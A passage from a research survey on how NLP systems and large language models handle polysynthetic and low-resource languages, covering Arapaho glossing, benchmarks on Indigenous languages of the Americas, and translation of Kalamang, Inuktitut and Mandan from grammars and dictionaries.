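The fine-tuned model did worse than the hand-written rules, but it was useful for filling the gaps they left. Its score fell from 90 percent on the first test set to 66 percent on the hand-divided words, partly because those words are shorter. They have 1.6 boundaries on average, compared with 3.5 in the first set, and the model tended to put too many boundaries in short words. Training on extra copies of short words did not help. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the hand-divided set, since other researchers had found some there.

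### Glossing Arapaho

A gloss gives the meaning of each morpheme, so a system has to do more than find the boundaries. *Findings of the SIGMORPHON 2023 Shared Task on Interlinear Glossing* (Ginn, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that included Arapaho, a polysynthetic language of the United States that had fewer than 200 speakers according to *Using Interlinear Glosses as Pivot in Low-Resource Multilingual Machine Translation* (2019). In one track, the words were already divided into morphemes, while in the other, systems had to find the morphemes themselves, which *Multiple Sources are Better Than One* (2024) describes as substantially harder. The winning system learned to divide words without seeing any correct divisions, then labelled each piece.

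Arapaho had by far the most training data of the contest's languages. *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) gives about 39,000 sentences for Arapaho and 31 for Gitksan, a language of western Canada. A good result on Arapaho therefore wouldn't show that a system can gloss a polysynthetic language that has little annotated text.

Later work has mostly tried to compensate for small training sets. *Multiple Sources are Better Than One* added outside knowledge to the winning system. *GlossLM* (2024) pretrained a single model on glossed text from many languages. *Learning Beyond Limits* (Yang and Nicolai, 2025) trained a model to segment and gloss at the same time, with additional examples written by a large language model. This significantly improved canonical segmentation in several of the contest's languages. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) also combines the two tasks.

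*CWoMP* (2026), which learns a representation of each morpheme, gives an Arapaho example of the kinds of error that remain. The phrase *ne'P honoo3itootowoo* means "I will tell it" ("3" stands for "th", and "P" marks a pause).

| | ne' | P | honoo3itoot | owoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist's gloss | that | pause | tell story | I |
| GlossLM | then | pause | tell of | I |
| CWoMP | then | pause | tell story | I |

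Both systems found the right number of morphemes and labelled the grammatical ending correctly. Their errors were in the choice of English words rather than the structure of the word being analysed. A strict score would count "tell of" as wrong, but it is close enough to "tell story" that a linguist could still use it. One short phrase can't show how common such near misses are.

### Large language models

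The contest systems learned from word lists or glossed sentences. Large language models are trained on far more text, but they process it in tokens, which makes their failures harder to explain. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada et al., 2024) tested several of them, including GPT-4, on Turkish and Finnish. The models had to build words from a root and a set of affixes, and to judge whether a given combination was valid. Some of the roots were invented, as in a wug test.

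The models judged combinations better than chance but did much worse than people. They did especially badly on invented roots, and their accuracy fell sharply as the number of morphemes grew.

Both weaknesses have more than one possible explanation. The models may not have learned a general rule for adding affixes. But a tokenizer is also likely to split an invented root into an unusual sequence of tokens, which could cause errors even in a model that knows the rule. Some decline on long words is also unavoidable. A model that placed each affix correctly 90 percent of the time would get 81 percent of words with two affixes right, but only 48 percent of words with seven. The contest systems' failures on Turkish are stronger evidence of a missing rule, because those systems had no tokenizer that could hide the letters. But they were far smaller, so their failures don't show that a large model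 lacks the same rules.

An experiment with invented grammars seems at first to contradict the idea that complex words are harder. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, gave six models 45 English sentences and asked them to change each one step by step to fit a different grammar. Eight of the nine grammars borrowed features from real languages, such as Turkish, Vietnamese and Welsh. The ninth combined features that rarely occur together. The answers were glosses, not words of a new language. In the ninth grammar, for example, "The children played in the park" becomes:

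DEF-ABS-PLUR-child DEF-LOC-SING-park RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play

The model has to replace words with their base forms, such as "children" with "child" and "played" with "play". Models did somewhat better in the six synthetic grammars, which express more through affixes, than in the three analytic ones. The correlation between grammar type and score was 0.32, which means grammar type accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

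The words the models had to reduce to base forms were always English, so this doesn't mean that models read synthetic languages more easily. In the analytic grammars, the models sometimes left an English noun or verb inflected. This is probably because a synthetic grammar makes the model attach a label such as PLUR to the noun, which makes the English plural redundant, while an analytic grammar may leave the noun unchanged.

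Complex words also did not make the task easy overall. The ninth grammar, which has many affixes, had an average error score of 85, compared with 28 for the grammar modelled on Welsh. But the ninth grammar also uses object-subject-verb order, which is very rare, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the affixes.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average error score of only 15 when given a summary of the grammar and four examples. In the sentence about the park, it put every required prefix in the right place, and its only mistakes were an unnecessary "in" and an extra label for the active voice. The task was simpler than building a real Inuktitut word, because the labels never change shape and hyphens separate the morphemes. This result suggests that a large model can put many morphemes in order if it is given the rules and the morphemes are easy to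 tell apart.

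## What do today's large language models know of these languages?

Large language models perform fairly well in a few Indigenous languages of the Americas and very poorly in most. In the published tests, the amount of text a language has online seems to affect performance more than its word structure does. None of these tests covers the newest commercial models, which may do better.

A model given a Rarámuri sentence can use only what it learned in training, unlike the models that were given the rules of an invented grammar.

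### Three tests in 13 languages

In *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models on the 13 languages of the 2025 AmericasNLP contest. They did not train the models any further. They describe four of the languages as polysynthetic.

In the first task, models had to identify the language of a sentence. When the wrong options were English, French and German, every model was right at least 94 percent of the time. Without any options, the three strongest models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) averaged 45 to 48 percent. They nearly always recognised Quechua, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Aymara, but almost never Bribri, Chatino or Otomí.

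The second task tests understanding. The model sees a Spanish sentence with a missing word, such as "Cuenta con 20 ___ por día" ("It has 20 ___ a day"), and chooses between calories, books, volunteers and dollars. The Spanish alone doesn't determine the answer, so the researchers then add the Guaraní version. It mentions people who work for free, so a model that can read Guaraní will pick "volunteers". The researchers removed every question that a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, could answer from the Spanish alone.

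The last three columns show how many percentage points the translation added to a model's accuracy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Language | Polysynthetic | Has a Wikipedia | Gemini names it (%) | Gain, Gemini | Gain, GPT-4.1 | Gain, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | no | yes | 100 | 45* | 34* | 36* |
| Guaraní | no | yes | 100 | 42* | 40* | 23* |
| Nahuatl | yes | yes | 99 | 39* | 26* | 29* |
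| Aymara | no | yes | 100 | 31* | 22* | 3 |
| Awajún | no | no | 20 | 12* | 10* | 11* |
| Shipibo-Konibo | no | no | 5 | 11* | 8* | 11* |
| Otomí | no | no | 1 | 10* | 7* | 1 |
| Wayuunaiki | no | yes | 97 | 9* | 0 | 0 |
| Wixarika | yes | no | 7 | 7* | 5 | 6* |
| Bribri | no | no | 0 | 4 | 7* | 6* |
| Chatino | no | no | 0 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Asháninka | yes | no | 42 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rarámuri | yes | no | 7 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

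All three models could make good use of Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl. DeepSeek recognised Aymara 95 percent of the time but apparently couldn't read it. No model gained significantly in Asháninka, Chatino or Rarámuri.

The small gains may not reflect understanding. Of the table's 39 comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if no model understood anything. Spanish loanwords in the translations could also reveal some answers.

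Recognising a language takes much less knowledge than understanding it. When Vasselli and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of all the possible languages with one example sentence from each, its accuracy at identifying Wixarika rose from 37 to 96 percent. One sentence can show a model what Wixarika spelling looks like, but it can't teach the model the language. GPT-4.1 also tended to guess Otomí, and gave that answer for 79 percent of the Bribri sentences, so its 43 percent accuracy on Otomí sentences overstates how well it recognises the language.

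The third task tested grammatical features such as tense and person, and covered only Nahuatl and Bribri. Gemini answered 66 percent of the Nahuatl questions correctly, DeepSeek 60 percent and GPT-4.1 55 percent, compared with 27 percent for random guessing. The smaller models scored close to random guessing. In Bribri, no model scored above 29 percent, and random guessing would score 22 percent. But nearly half of the Nahuatl questions concern person, so a model that always answered "third person" to those might also beat random guessing. The paper doesn't report the score for always giving the most common answer.

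### Scarce text or complex words?

The five Indigenous languages that the models recognised most reliably are the five with their own Wikipedia edition. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia helps because its pages pair a language's name with text in that language. They add that having an edition may just be a sign that a language has a larger presence online.

A few hundred Wikipedia articles may be enough for a model to learn to recognise a language, but not to read it. The Wayuunaiki edition had 695 articles in January 2026, compared with 24,000 for Quechua. Gemini and GPT-4.1 recognised Wayuunaiki over 90 percent of the time, but the translation added 9 points for Gemini and nothing for GPT-4.1.

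Word structure can't explain the main divide, because Nahuatl is polysynthetic and is one of the languages the models know best. Word structure might still have a smaller effect. Among the eight languages without a Wikipedia, the translation added an average of 3 points across the three models in the three polysynthetic languages and 7 points in the other five. This fits the idea that complex words do more harm when text is scarce. But the polysynthetic languages also have less parallel text in the AmericasNLP data, about 11,000 sentence pairs on average compared with 15,000 for the others, and eight languages are too few to separate the two causes.

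### Grammar questions about 2,660 languages

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) covers far more languages, but with a different kind of test. Its multiple-choice questions are based on the 192 features in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm". They test what a model knows about a language, not whether it can read it, so a model could learn the answers from a grammar written in English.

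GPT-4o averaged 36.7 percent, Llama 3.3 26.5 percent and Gemma 3 24.6 percent, while random guessing would score 23.4 percent. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would score 53.9 percent, higher than all three models, without using the name of the language. However, this strategy requires knowing which answers are most common, and the models were not given that information.

Many languages in the database have only a few recorded features, which makes their scores unreliable. Arčon and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 100 well-described languages. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 70 percent for Hebrew and English to 25 percent for Maricopa, an Indigenous language of Arizona. Accuracy rose with the resource class that Joshi and colleagues had assigned to each language, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Across the whole database the correlation was only 0.23, probably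 in part because of the unreliable scores.

The researchers also compared eight possible predictors of accuracy. In all three models, the number of Wikipedia articles ranked first, similarity to English third and language family last. None of the eight measured word structure separately. The database includes polysynthetic languages such as West Greenlandic and Navajo, but Arčon and colleagues neither count them nor report a score for them as a group. Their results show that models have low accuracy on the grammar of poorly documented languages, but not whether accuracy is even lower for polysynthetic ones.

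### Correct and incorrect sentences

MultiBLiMP tests grammar more directly. It has 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. Each pair contains a correct sentence and one with an agreement error, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out" in English. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

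*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) sorts the languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The table shows the accuracy of models before they were trained as chatbots. The last column gives the average accuracy of the largest models of six families.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Gemma 3 (27B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Six families |
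|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 83.2 |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.3 |

Models do very well on this task in agglutinative languages with plenty of text, despite the long words. Gemma 4 scored 99.2 percent in Hungarian and 97.4 percent in Finnish, compared with 98.4 percent in English. The test can't show how much long words matter when text is scarce, because it only includes languages with agreement and so leaves out the obvious comparison, analytic languages such as Vietnamese and Igbo.

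MultiBLiMP also provides little evidence about polysynthetic languages. It has no Inuit or Yupik language, and its clearest polysynthetic examples are two varieties of Nahuatl, both in the group with the least text. Together, the two varieties supply only 245 pairs.

The larger variety, Highland Puebla Nahuatl, has 207 pairs, on which the smallest Gemma 4 model scored 68.6 percent and the largest 71.0 percent. In Komi-Zyrian, an agglutinative language of Russia in the same group, the score rose from 62.5 to 78.8 percent. The larger models had evidently learned more about Komi-Zyrian agreement, while in Nahuatl all of the models may be relying on a crude cue, such as preferring the more common verb form. The difference could be an effect of word structure, but the group includes languages with almost no web text and languages with millions of tokens, so Nahuatl and Komi-Zyrian may not have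 had equal amounts of text. The other Nahuatl variety has only 38 pairs, too few to distinguish the largest model's score of 58 percent from guessing.

Results also depend on how researchers question a model. The chatbot version of Llama 3 scored 79 percent when Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences, but only 57 percent when they asked it which one was correct. The tests by Vasselli and colleagues also required explicit answers, so they could underestimate a model's knowledge. In the languages with the least text, however, even the scores based on probabilities were often close to chance, so there was little knowledge to underestimate.

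Training a model as a chatbot also seems to weaken its grammar. Across the six families, accuracy fell from 65.3 to 62.5 percent in the group of languages with the least text. Even where the original models had been equally sure of a correct answer, the chatbot versions were more likely to get it wrong in these languages than in those with the most text. Part of the overall loss may come from the test, because the chatbots received each sentence inside a chat template, while the original models received plain text. Introducing the sentence with a line in its own language improved the chatbots' scores, mostly in languages with little text.

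### English is not always the best language

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) found that a model's English score is not necessarily the best it can do, although researchers often treat it that way. They asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short comprehension questions in 12 languages, none of them polysynthetic. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary".

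| Language | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Catalan | 92 | 87 | 77 | 94 |
| Italian | 89 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| English | 82 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Turkish | 78 | 85 | 88 | 96 |
| Japanese | 59 | 59 | 51 | 98 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Grok-3 did about equally well in its five best languages, including English. People scored at least 94 percent in every language, so differences in how hard the translated questions were can't easily explain the models' results.

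This doesn't contradict the findings about scarce text, because all 12 languages have plenty of it. Catalan has far less than English, but it is still in Chen and Jumelet's second-best group. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish. With so few languages, three of which are Spanish or its close relatives, it is hard to know how general this pattern is.

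Their results matter for how researchers measure gaps, because a language's gap from English doesn't necessarily show how far the model's score in that language falls short of what the model can do. If DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 percent on the same questions in Inuktitut, that would be 20 points below its English score but 38 below its Italian score.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly what Nahuatl or Greenlandic text most models were trained on. For example, the developers of the models that Chen and Jumelet tested have not released their training data. For many small languages, the text available to developers is largely Bible translations and other religious works, along with scattered web pages and perhaps a Wikipedia edition. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from religious translations, but they contain little modern vocabulary.

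Wikipedia covers more subjects, but anyone can edit it, including people who don't speak the language. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that many small editions are full of machine-translated text. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

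Wikipedia's language committee decided on 12 September 2025 to close the Greenlandic edition because its quality was so poor (Meta-Wiki, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, 2025). Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Early Greenlandic translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense. One administrator with academic training in Greenlandic had been finding and deleting this text without a community to help. The committee concluded that the edition could harm the language.

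According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic.

Bad pages can also make later models worse. A translation program with little Greenlandic training data produces a faulty article, and someone who can't check it publishes it. Developers then collect the page as training text for a new model, which learns the errors and may help people write more faulty articles. The less genuine text a language has, the more damage this can do. A thousand bad articles of 200 words each would be a negligible addition to English text, but in St. Lawrence Island Yupik they would contain nearly as many words as the book collection that Schwartz and colleagues assembled.

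Polysynthetic languages may be especially vulnerable because errors are hard to filter out automatically. A page full of unknown words is suspicious in English, but even a well-written page of Greenlandic contains many word forms that a program has never seen. A finite-state analyser could reject some impossible words, but it would also reject correct ones missing from its dictionary.

It is unclear how much bad text has harmed models in these languages. The accounts of the Greenlandic edition describe the quality of its articles but not their effect on models trained on them. Closing the edition doesn't remove the articles from existing training data. The committee asked for any remaining content to go to the Incubator, Wikipedia's site for trial editions, where Greenlandic speakers could still use it to start again.

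### Would the newest models do better?

The four studies differ in how recent their models are and in how much they say about polysynthetic languages.

| Study | Published | Languages | Polysynthetic languages | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arčon and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,660 | not counted | Gemma 3 (2025) |
| Moskvina and colleagues | February 2026 | 12 | none | Grok-3 (2025) |
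| Vasselli and colleagues | March 2026 | 13 | 4 | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
| Chen and Jumelet | October 2026 | 101 | at least 2 Nahuatl varieties | Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 (2026) |

None of these tests gives a score for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Some other recent tests use even older models. In *LLM Probe*, Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026) tested models on Tigrinya, a low-resource language that isn't polysynthetic. The models included Mistral-7B, which was first released in 2023.

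The existing results are mixed on how quickly newer models improve. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at translating into Inuktitut, but on MultiBLiMP's languages with the least text, accuracy rose only from 66.7 percent with Gemma 3 to 68.6 percent with Gemma 4, and from 63.3 percent with Qwen 3 to 66.3 percent with Qwen 3.5. The Gemma and Qwen models are small enough for researchers to run themselves, and the largest commercial models may have learned more from the same scarce text. Testing this would be cheap, as Vasselli and colleagues spent only about $50 on access to commercial models for all three of their tasks.

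## Can a model learn such a language from a grammar and a dictionary?

So far, models can only partly learn such a language from a grammar and a dictionary. With a word list and example sentences, a model can produce rough translations in a language it has hardly seen, but grammatical explanations add little to its scores. For polysynthetic languages, the best results come from a test in which a rule-based program had already divided the words into morphemes.

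A user can put a language's grammar and dictionary into the prompt and ask the model to translate a sentence without further training. This approach is attractive because linguists have described many languages that have almost no digital text. Over half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, as Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*

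### The Kalamang benchmark

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues introduced the first benchmark of this kind, Machine Translation from One Book, in 2023. It uses Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia with almost no presence on the web. The materials are a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences. Tanzer's team also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Cartridges* (2025). Researchers now use the same materials to test general methods of learning from documents, including *SIEVE* (2026), which tries to store what a model learns from a text in its parameters.

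For comparison, a person who didn't speak Kalamang translated the test sentences using the same materials. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the models' translations were better than nonsense but worse than this person's. The same was true when Google's Gemini team repeated the comparison in 2024.

Aycock and colleagues see several problems with these comparisons. The tests used only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and the person could learn from earlier sentences while translating later ones. In the Gemini team's version, the person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, also rated both their own translations and the models'.

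### Explanations or example sentences?

A grammar book contains both explanations and hundreds of translated examples. Aycock and colleagues tested which of these helped by giving them separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that could read the whole book at once. They combined the test sentences into one set of 100. The table shows the chrF++ scores.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
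|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences, tidied up and glossed | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

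The explanations did worse than the word list, although they were nine times as long. Adding them to the example sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and slightly lowered the score for translation into English. With the word list and extra sentences also in the prompt, the whole book scored 3 points higher than the example sentences in one direction and half a point lower in the other.

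Aycock and colleagues attribute even the gains to vocabulary. Explanations quote Kalamang words, so longer prompts contain more of the words in the test. The researchers plotted each prompt's score against the share of test words it contained, and the points lay close to a straight line. Vocabulary could therefore account for the results, but with so few prompts, a small benefit from the explanations would be hard to detect.

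The researchers trained a small translation model, a version of NLLB-200, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 translating into English.

A grammar book made Gemini worse at translating into Guaraní, a language it could already translate to some extent. Gemini scored 26.6 without help, 25.8 with the book's examples and 22.2 with the whole book. The model may have had trouble finding the relevant lines in such a long prompt.

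### When explanations do help

Explanations can help with an easier task. In *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 19,612 example sentences from grammars of 18 languages, removed one word from each and asked models to choose it from four options. One wrong option resembled the right one in form, another in meaning, and the third came from the same chapter. The models first saw the sentence divided into morphemes. The researchers then added, in turn, the glosses of the other words, the paragraph of the grammar that the example illustrates (with the answer hidden) and an English translation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

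| Information given | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 39.6 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| + glosses | 48.2 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| + explanation | 65.5 | 61.8 | 57.3 |
| + translation | 81.2 | 77.0 | 73.9 |

The explanation added between 11 and 17 points. This doesn't contradict the Kalamang results, because here the models didn't have to search a book for the right paragraph or produce a word themselves. The researchers had already found the paragraph, and the right word was among the options.

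The models still missed small grammatical differences. In Komnzo, a language of New Guinea, DeepSeek had to complete a sentence meaning "do it with the tools here". It chose *zane*, "here", instead of *zane=me*, where the ending *=me* means "with".

Only 7 percent of LINGGYM's questions come from chapters on morphology, compared with 85 percent from chapters on syntax. None of its 18 languages is Inuit or Yupik. LINGGYM is therefore better evidence that models can apply a rule they are given than that they can handle very long words.

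### Inuktitut words from their parts

Kalamang isn't polysynthetic either. In *bal se sor=at na* ("the dog ate the fish"), the words mean "dog", "already", "fish" and "eat", and the only ending, *=at*, marks the fish as the object. A reader who looks up each word can guess the meaning without knowing any grammar. This fails in Yupik, where many words are new combinations that no dictionary lists. The reader has to divide each word into morphemes, undo the sound changes, look up the parts and work out what they mean together.

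Elsner and Needle tested the last of these steps with GPT-3 in 2023. They gave the model the dictionary definition of each morpheme in the 219 Inuktitut dictionary words for which they had a usable analysis. For *saviggirunnaqtutit*, "you can bring your knife", the prompt listed "metal" and "snow-knife" for *savik*, followed by definitions of the three suffixes.

Without definitions, GPT-3 scored 0.4 BLEU and translated the word as "We are thankful". Writing the definitions one after another, with no model, scored 6.2. The table shows how GPT-3 did with definitions, both alone and after five other words with their translations.

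| Information given | BLEU, no sample words | BLEU, five sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| Definitions and examples of use | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| The same, with a short grammar lesson | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Step-by-step grammatical reasoning | – | 13.9 |

These scores are low, but they understate the quality of some translations. Given definitions and examples of use, GPT-3 produced "you are able to bring a snow-knife", which shares few words with the reference but has nearly the same meaning. It translated *tuktuliaqsimajut*, "they are out caribou hunting", as "they have gone caribou hunting".

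The grammar lesson made no clear difference. It covered how the first morpheme usually determines whether the word is a noun or a verb, how suffixes can change this, and how a verb's ending identifies its subject and object. Asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to make the answers worse. In the caribou word, GPT-3 correctly identified *tuktu* as a noun but failed to account for *-liaq-*, "hunt", which turns it into a verb. It then left out "they" and answered "hunted caribou". Elsner and Needle suggest that a clearer lesson or a more capable model might do better.

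Some errors came from choosing the wrong definition. In *uvunga*, "to this spot here", the ending *-unga* means "to", but the dictionary also lists a root *unga*, "to long for". GPT-3 answered "longing for". A reader who knew that roots come first in a word would have ruled out that definition.

The researchers also reversed the task, giving GPT-3 a translated word and the definitions of all its morphemes except one. It correctly defined *aullaq* as "to leave". But for *-vik*, which forms words for places, it gave "bay, inlet, or cove", probably because *vik* means "bay" in Swedish and Norwegian. Such guesses would be risky in a dictionary because they sound plausible to anyone who doesn't know Inuktitut.

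The experiment shows that a general model can combine the meanings of Inuktitut morphemes even if it knows almost nothing of the language. It doesn't show that the model can find those morphemes, because the Uqailaut analyser found them, and the researchers used the dictionary's own partial divisions to choose among its analyses. GPT-3 also wrote only in English, so it never had to build an Inuktitut word.

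### Invented languages

Real languages make it difficult to tell why a translation failed. Petty and colleagues instead generated pairs of invented languages with a synchronous context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence in both languages at once. They illustrate the idea with English and Japanese:

verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

verb → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

object → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩

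The left half of each pair gives "open the box", and the right half gives "hako wo akemasu". The model receives all the rules and a sentence in one language, but no translated examples. The grammar determines the correct translation, so the researchers could require an exact match. They didn't need chrF or BLEU, both of which made the models look better than they were.

One study tested GPT-5 and Gemma 3 models with grammars of 25 to nearly 10,000 rules, counting each vocabulary word as a rule. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about the number a human language would need. It also fell as the sentences grew longer, but less steeply.

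Different word order in the two languages made almost no difference, but word structure did. In some of the languages, verbs had an ending for person and number:

| Meaning | Without endings | With endings |
|---|---|---|
| I + verb | ni tor | ni torik |
| he or she + verb | su tor | su toro |
| they + verb | ren tor | ren toron |

GPT-5 did best when neither language had such endings and worst when translating from a language without them into one with them. It can't have lost points for choosing the wrong ending, because any of a verb's possible forms counted as correct. The right entry may have been harder to find because each verb had several similar forms.

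The languages in Petty and colleagues' study mark person and number with a single ending, which is far simpler than the structure of a Yupik verb. They also have no productive derivation or sound changes, and each word has a counterpart in the other language. Petty and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on this part of the task.

Most of GPT-5's mistakes involved vocabulary. It often used the wrong word from the right language, left a word untranslated or omitted one. Unfamiliar scripts also reduced accuracy, even though the grammar was the same. Accuracy was lower in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, lower still in Hebrew, and zero in Hebrew with vowel marks. The experiment didn't include Inuktitut syllabics, but a model might have similar trouble copying them.

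Petty and colleagues see their results as evidence that models can use grammatical descriptions without example translations, contrary to what Aycock and colleagues found. But the two studies used different kinds of grammar. An invented grammar is short, complete and unambiguous, while a linguist's grammar describes a language in prose, with exceptions, for readers who know the terminology. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

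### Making training data from a grammar of Mandan

A developer can also use a grammar book to produce more training sentences. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Kalamang; Tuatschin, an analytic variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland; and Mandan, a critically endangered polysynthetic language of the United States.

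Their program extracts example sentences, a word list and grammatical rules from the book. It then replaces a word in an example with another of the same kind, and Gemini 2.5 Flash uses the relevant rules to give the new word its correct form. In an invented English equivalent, replacing "dogs" with "child" in "the dogs sleep" would require the plural "children", not "childs".

The researchers varied three things: the kind of word replaced (noun, verb, adjective or adverb), whether Gemini saw short rules or whole sections of the book, and how many new sentences each original produced (5, 10, 15 or 20). That gives 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 configurations per language. For each one, they trained a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it translate 500 other sentences from the book into English. The table shows chrF++ scores.

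| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without help | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Rules in the prompt | 25.3 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Book sections in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Training on the book's own sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Training on new sentences, average of 32 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Training on new sentences, best of 32 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Configurations better than the book's own sentences | 75% | 59% | 16% |

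No method worked well for Mandan. Adding sections of the grammar to the prompt raised Gemini's score by 16.5 points in Kalamang but by less than one point in Mandan. Training on generated sentences usually did worse than training on the few hundred real ones. The best configuration gained 3.3 points, but it was chosen by its score on the test itself, so part of the gain may be luck.

Some of the generated Mandan sentences were ungrammatical. For example, Gemini added an ending for verbs that take an object to a stem that can't take an object. With 20 new sentences for each original, all eight configurations fell below the baseline, and the trained models began to write grammatical labels instead of translations.

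Polysynthesis is a plausible cause of the poor result in Mandan, but there are others. The Mandan grammar has no glossary, so the researchers took the word list from a separate dictionary and got only 459 entries, compared with 2,558 for Kalamang and 1,788 for Tuatschin. If vocabulary matters as much as Aycock and colleagues found, the short list alone could explain much of the poor result. Book sections in the prompt also helped little in Tuatschin, which has simple words. Repeating the Kalamang experiment with only 459 entries would show how much the missing words matter.

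### Training models to use reference works

The models in the prompting tests had received no training in how to use a dictionary or grammar. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to teach this as a general skill. Their prompts contained two dictionary entries for each word of the sentence to be translated, three or five similar sentences with translations, and, where available, two passages from a grammar. They trained small models on varieties of Romansh and seven other languages, then tested them on languages missing from that training.

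They compared two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reference translation. In reinforcement learning, it writes several translations of the same sentence. The program standardises their chrF scores within that group, as WMT does with human ratings. Training then makes translations with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The table shows chrF scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

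| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties used in training, into German | 34.1 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| English into Kalamang | 25.6 | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| English into Guaraní | 17.3 | 6.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of five new languages | 18.3 | 9.2 | 26.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning for languages in the training data, but on average it made the model worse at new ones. Reinforcement learning improved translation into all five new languages. When the researchers removed the reference materials from the test prompts, the average score of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 27 to 12. It had become better at using the materials without learning the languages.

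To see which materials mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested further models with one part missing.

| Materials | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No example sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

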